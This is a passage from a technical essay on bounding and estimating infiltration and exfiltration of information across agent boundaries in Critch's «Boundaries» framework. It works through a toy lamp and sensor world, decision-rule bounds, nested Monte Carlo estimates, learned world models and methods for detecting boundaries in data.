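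Any certified flow is also a lower bound on capacity, but with uniformly random inputs it can be far below the capacity. Suppose 20 switches have about a million possible settings, of which 1,024 each put the inside into a different state and the rest do nothing. If coin flips set the switches, an active setting comes up about once in 1,024 trials, and the flow is only 0.02 bits. The capacity is 10 bits, because a sender who knows the active settings can choose to send only those.

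An experimenter can get closer to the capacity by searching for active settings. In this example, 10,000 random trials would reveal about ten. If the experimenter then runs a second experiment, choosing at random among these ten and one inactive setting, the flow is log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. The known-entropy bound and the randomization test remain valid for the second experiment as long as the experimenter fixes the new distribution before it begins.

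Searching works only when responses occur often enough to guide it, and the container with the secret 40-bit trigger would almost never respond. Experiments can therefore raise the lower bound on capacity, but they can't lower an upper bound without some knowledge of the mechanism.

To certify exfiltration, the experimenter sets part of the viscera to random values and trains a decoder to recover them from the next passive boundary and environment. This is straightforward for a program in a sealed computer. The experimenter writes random strings into its memory and tries to read them from outside one step later, before the program can express them through its outputs. In an animal, changing the inside without disturbing the boundary is much harder than changing the surroundings.

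Experiments are most restricted when the agent is a human being. Researchers may not rearrange a person's surroundings at will, and a trial that tried to get random signals past someone's perceptions would itself be the kind of intrusion that infiltration measures. «Boundaries», Part 3a mentions the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects that has legal force in the United States and in which respect for autonomy is central. Researchers can randomise small things with consent, or look for cases where nature has done the randomising. Candès and colleagues give one such case, admixture mapping, which traces disease genes in people of mixed ancestry. Researchers essentially know the distribution of the genetic variables there without controlling it, but most of what surrounds a person has no known distribution.

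## Calculating flow inside a world model

Experiments can show that information leaks across a boundary, but they can't give a useful upper bound on the leak, because nobody knows everything the mechanism might do. A world model removes this obstacle, at least for the world it describes. It is a simulator or learned model that gives the probability of each next state given the current one. An analyst can use these probabilities to calculate the flow or bound it from above and below.

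### A world small enough to enumerate

Consider a device in a room, with one bit for each part of the world. E is a lamp in the room, P is a light sensor, V is a memory cell and A is an indicator on the device's case. At each step:

- The lamp keeps its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches.
- The sensor takes on the lamp's present state, so P′ = E.
- The memory copies the sensor with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2, light reaches the memory directly and it copies the lamp instead.
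- The indicator copies the memory, so A′ = V.

All four bits start as independent fair coins. From the second step on, the sensor holds the lamp's previous state, so given V, A and P, the lamp matches the sensor with probability 0.9. V determines A′, so only V′ can contribute to the infiltration.

The exact calculation goes through every combination of values. The table covers P = 0, and P = 1 is its mirror image.

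| Lamp | Probability given P = 0 | Chance that V′ = 0 | Divergence, bits | Contribution, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.9 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| On | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.430 | 0.043 |

Someone who can't see the lamp expects V′ = 0 with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. The fourth column is the KL divergence from each row's distribution to this prediction, and the last column is that divergence times the row's probability. The infiltration is the sum of the last column, 0.069 bits. Exfiltration is zero because neither the sensor nor the lamp responds to the memory.

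At the first step, the lamp and the sensor are still unrelated, and the same calculation gives 0.108 bits. This is therefore the maximum over time, while the average over a long history approaches 0.069 bits.

The method works for any finite world, but the computation it requires grows exponentially. If each part has n bits, the world has 2^(4n) states, and each state requires a probability for every possible next state of the viscera and active boundary, for a total of 2^(6n) probabilities.

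| Bits in each part | States | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 64 |
| 2 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 1 million | 1.1 billion |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion probabilities per second, the calculation takes about a second with five bits in each part and about 37 years with ten. The analyst also has to update the distribution over states at each step, which takes 2^(8n) operations in a world without special structure, or about 18 minutes per step for five bits.

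Most worlds have structure, which can simplify the calculation. If the inside's next state depends directly on only a few environmental variables, the analyst can drop the rest of E from the formula without error, because it adds nothing once those few variables and the present system and boundary are given. In a cellular automaton, for example, only the environmental cells that touch the system matter. But the formula still requires the probabilities of those few variables given all of V, A and P, and those probabilities depend on the whole history.

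### A ceiling from any decision rule

For larger worlds, an analyst can bound the infiltration without enumerating anything. As before, let S′ be the next viscera and active boundary, and W the present system and boundary. Write p(s′|w,e) for the true transition and r(s′|w) for any decision rule, which predicts S′ without seeing the environment. For every outcome,

ln [p(s′|w,e) / r(s′|w)] = ln [p(s′|w,e) / p(s′|w)] + ln [p(s′|w) / r(s′|w)].

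Now average each term over all moments and outcomes. The left side becomes the average KL divergence from the true transition to the rule, one of the two measures that Critch suggests for a rule's "description error". The first term on the right becomes the infiltration. The second becomes the rule's misfit, its average divergence from the best possible blind prediction. So

description error = infiltration + misfit.

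Misfit is never negative, so the description error of any decision rule is an upper bound on infiltration. Poole and colleagues give the same bound for ordinary mutual information and credit it to Barber and Agakov. In the estimate that compares a blind and a sighted predictor, the sighted predictor's misfit could invalidate such a bound. Here the sighted predictor is the true transition, which has no misfit, so the bound holds.

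For the device, a rule that expects the memory to copy the sensor with probability 0.95 has a description error of 0.087 bits, made up of 0.069 bits of infiltration and 0.018 bits of misfit. A rule that is certain of a copy has infinite error, because it gives no probability to failed copies, which happen 2% of the time.

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch infers that if a rule describes a system well, the infiltration can't be too large. When description error is measured by KL divergence, the identity proves this and gives a numerical bound. But the inference can fail when the error is an average Wasserstein distance, which the essay also allows. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose V′ = aV + bP + cE, with no noise and c equal to one billionth. A rule that ignores E is wrong by only about a billionth, but the infiltration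 is infinite.

Exfiltration has a similar upper bound. Critch defines a situation rule as a prediction of the next passive boundary and environment that ignores the viscera. The description error of any situation rule is at least as large as the exfiltration. A tight bound is harder to get here, because a situation rule has to predict the system's entire surroundings.

### When sampling gives a reliable ceiling

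If a world is too large to enumerate, the analyst can simulate N moments and average the logarithm of p(s′|w,e)/r(s′|w). Hoeffding's inequality applies to this average as long as the log ratios stay within a fixed range. For the device and the rule with probability 0.95, they lie between −0.25 and 2 bits. With 10,000 independent runs, the margin at 99% confidence is 0.034 bits, so the certified ceiling is typically about 0.12 bits, compared with 0.09 bits for a million runs.

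The earlier proof that every distribution-free upper bound is infinite doesn't apply here, because it relies on an imagined world that an analyst who knows the transition function can rule out.

The analyst can cap the log ratios by adjusting the rule. If S′ has k possible values, spreading 1% of the rule's probability evenly over them ensures that no log ratio exceeds ln(100k). The analyst can also replace very negative log ratios with a fixed minimum, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

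A wide range of log ratios makes the result useless, though still valid. Suppose a leak opens in one step out of ten million and then transmits a million bits, so the average flow is 0.1 bits. A million simulated steps have a 90% chance of missing it. The certificate remains correct because the largest log ratio is about a million bits, which makes the margin about 1,500 bits. Someone who can read the simulator's code can do better by starting some of the simulated moments with the leak open and weighting the results by the true probability of that state.

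### Nested Monte Carlo

The best decision rule is the average of the true transition over all environments that could occur with the same W. When nobody can calculate this average, the analyst can approximate it by sampling:

1. Draw a moment (w, e₀) from φ, and simulate its next inside s′.
2. Draw M alternative environments e₁, …, e_M from the distribution of E given w.
3. Calculate the probability of s′ with each environment, p(s′|w,e_m).
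4. Divide the probability of s′ with the true environment e₀ by the average of the probabilities, and take the logarithm.
5. Repeat for many moments and average the results.

Statisticians call this nested Monte Carlo, because each random sample of a moment requires another sample inside it. Everything depends on whether the average in step 4 includes the true environment:

upper estimate: ln [ p(s′|w,e₀) / ((1/M) Σ_{m=1..M} p(s′|w,e_m)) ]

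lower estimate: ln [ p(s′|w,e₀) / ((1/(M+1)) Σ_{m=0..M} p(s′|w,e_m)) ].

Leaving e₀ out gives an upper bound in expectation. The alternatives don't depend on e₀ or s′, so their average is a decision rule and the previous bound applies.

Including e₀ gives a lower bound in expectation. If the true environment is placed at a random position among the M alternatives, the lower estimate is, on average, the information that s′ gives about that position to someone who can see all M + 1 environments. This cannot exceed the information that s′ gives about the true environment itself. It also cannot exceed ln(M + 1), because there are only M + 1 positions. Poole and colleagues point out that the lower estimate is InfoNCE with the best possible critic, so no critic needs to be trained.

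Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, developed bounds of this kind to find the experiment that will reveal the most about an unknown quantity. The unknown quantity corresponds to the environment, and the experiment's outcome to the inside at the next time step.

For the device, the lower estimate averages 0.019 bits with one alternative, 0.055 with ten and 0.068 with a hundred. The true value is 0.069. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) proves that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/M.

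In the same example, the upper estimate has an infinite expected value for every M. This is because the lamp may agree with the sensor in all the alternatives, which makes a memory that disagrees with the sensor impossible. With 100 alternatives, this happens about once in 1.9 million moments, so a run of 10,000 moments will almost certainly miss it and return an ordinary-looking number.

Foster and colleagues identify this as the main way the upper bound fails. None of the alternatives explains the outcome, so the estimated blind prediction is far too low. Nested Monte Carlo is also slow. Its error is inversely proportional to the cube root of the total computation, so making the error ten times smaller takes a thousand times as much computation.

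Both estimates are poor for large flows. When 100 internal switches each copy a random environmental switch with 11% error, the total flow is 50 bits. With 1,000 alternatives, the lower estimate reaches only 10 bits and the upper one averages roughly 80. A simple decision rule that treats the internal switches as fair coins does far better. Its description error is exactly 50 bits, because fair coins are the best blind prediction.

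To remedy this, Foster and colleagues train a network to predict the unknown from the outcome. They draw alternatives from its predictions and reweight the probabilities to correct for the unequal sampling. For the switches, a perfect network would copy the inside and flip each switch with probability 0.11. Both estimates would then be 50 bits with a single alternative. With an imperfect network, both bounds still hold in expectation but are looser.

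### Where the alternatives come from

Step 2 requires sampling alternatives from the distribution of E given w, which a transition function doesn't supply. The design of experiments doesn't usually involve this difficulty. At the first step, the analyst can usually sample from the starting distribution, having chosen it. At later steps, the relation between W and E depends on everything that has happened since. The analyst could rerun the simulation until the same w recurs, but this takes about a million runs per match if W consists of twenty switches in equally likely positions, and it never happens if W is continuous.

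The upper bound stays valid when the alternatives are drawn from the wrong distribution, because their average is still a decision rule, though a worse one. The lower bound can become invalid. In the earlier example, the organism's skin sensor always matches the air temperature, so the infiltration is zero even if the air acts directly on the inside. If the air does act directly and the analyst draws alternative temperatures without regard to the sensor, the lower estimate will be positive, because it measures how the inside would respond if an experimenter varied the air temperature independently of the sensor, rather than the flow that occurs naturally.

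Many simulators also have continuous states and no noise. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, show that conditional mutual information is either zero or infinite for a wide class of deterministic maps. A finite value computed for such a simulator can therefore depend more on the computer's number format than on the size of the leak.

Noise in a simulator normally comes from a pseudorandom generator. If the analyst counts the generator's internal state as part of E, every random event inside the system becomes infiltration. To avoid this, the analyst has to treat the generator as a source of true randomness outside the four parts.

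### When the model is learned

For a learned world model, all these calculations give the flow in the model, which may differ from the flow in the world even when the calculation is exact. Training data leave some of the model's behaviour undetermined. For example, two models of the organism with the skin sensor, one with a leak and one without, can fit a recording equally well. If the analyst simulates the experiment with random air temperatures, the two models give different infiltrations, and only data from a real experiment could show which is right.

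Training can also produce a model that omits a leak present in the data. Leaving out the direct route from the environment to the inside increases a model's log loss, and for the best model without that route, the increase exactly equals the infiltration. If a model's log loss on video is 10,000 bits per frame, a leak of half a bit per frame accounts for 0.005% of the loss. A model could omit the leak and still score very well on any overall measure of accuracy, but a calculation of the flow inside it would return zero.

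A learned model may also have no viscera to point to. Many world models compress their observations into latent variables, and nothing in ordinary training makes each of these belong to the inside, the boundary or the environment. Suppose that V and E are independent, with variance 1, and never influence each other:

V′ = 0.9V + noise, E′ = 0.1E + noise,

where each noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A model stores their sum z₁ = V + E and their difference z₂ = V − E. It has lost nothing, but in these coordinates

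z₁′ = 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂ + noise.

An analyst who labels z₁ the viscera and z₂ the environment will calculate an infiltration of 2.04 bits per step across a boundary that doesn't leak. Decoding the latent variables into observations restores sensible labels. But the observations usually omit part of the state, so the calculation then has the errors caused by incomplete records of V, A and P.

The decision-rule bound also loses its guarantee on real data, because a learned transition has its own error. The nested estimate may be unstable in practice too. *CLUB* (2020) reports that the leave-one-out upper bound remained numerically unstable in real-world applications when a learned conditional distribution replaced the true one.

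Experiments can show that a world model is wrong. Suppose the model's calculated flow is at most 10 bits under some random setting of the environment, but the known-entropy bound shows that at least 45 bits flow in the real system under the same setting. Then the model is missing a channel. If the bound is instead well below the model's figure, the result is inconclusive, because the decoder may have been too weak.

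### Finding the boundary in the data

So far the analyst has known which variables belong to the inside. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) try to identify them from recordings. They use the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which defines things by their Markov blankets. Their algorithm labels every recorded element, such as a particle, as object, boundary or environment at each moment. A few hidden variables summarise each group and follow linear dynamics. The algorithm alternates between updating the labels, the hidden variables and the parameters, and favours the simplest overall description.

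Labels can change over time, so the boundary can move through the material. In a simulated burning fuse, the algorithm usually labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the reaction zone as its boundary. It sometimes labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these less sensible labellings scored worse.

For Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass on each other's momentum, the algorithm commonly found two answers. In the more frequent one, the moving balls are the object and the balls in the middle of a collision are the boundary. In the other, the stationary balls are the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. In a simulation of a cell-like structure in Particle Lenia, a version of Lenia made of particles, Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects and the algorithm used five. These included a disordered starting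 state and two forms each of the membrane and the nucleus. The labels of eight particles kept changing.

The algorithm does not measure leaks, because it sets the direct influences between object and environment to zero in advance. In the fitted model, information can pass between them only through the boundary, so a real leak can only show up as extra noise or a different labelling. Beck and Ramstead also write that their version "cannot be relied upon for prediction", because it treats nonlinear effects as noise and its labels become uninformative without fresh data. It therefore can't serve as a world model for calculating flows.

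Critch's definition allows moving labels. A comment on *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* notes that his boundary is a function of the state of the world, so which particles belong to it can depend on where they are. However, the split must be lossless, so the object's position has to be assigned to one of the four parts, and which part it is assigned to can affect both flows.

Other proposals start from mutual information itself. Hallgren's *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut* connects the variables in a graph, weights each link by mutual information, and looks for the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits the graph. This is fast, but pairwise weights miss joint effects. If V′ depends on whether two environmental switches match, each switch alone can have zero mutual information with V′, so the cut misses the leak. Pairwise weights also overcount redundant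 information. If a hundred switches always agree, the cut counts the same information a hundred times.

Zarncke's program in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* merged agents that shared resources and classified separate solar panels as one agent because they all responded to the sun in the same way. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no Markov blanket with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space, where 1 means inside and outside are fully independent given the local blanket. This score is closer to Critch's graded measures, although it has a maximum of 1 and does not measure flow in bits.

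A search for the least leaky boundary tends to understate the leak if it uses the same data to choose the boundary and to measure its leak. If 100 candidate boundaries all leak half a bit and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03 bits, the lowest estimate will be about 0.42 bits. As with the maximum over time, the analyst should measure the chosen boundary on fresh data.

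### No published values

No one appears to have published a numerical value of infiltration or exfiltration for any system, real or simulated. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines both quantities without calculating either. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* applies them to social behaviour in words, and notes that one can draw boundaries with zero exfiltration and nonzero infiltration, as in the device with the lamp. Zarncke reports no flows either.

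Computers are fast enough to calculate the flow exactly in small worlds. For a cellular automaton with five two-state cells in each part, a computer doing a billion operations per second would take about a day to calculate exact values for the first hundred steps, even without using the fact that each cell depends only on its neighbours. But somebody would first have to choose the starting distribution and decide which cells are the viscera.
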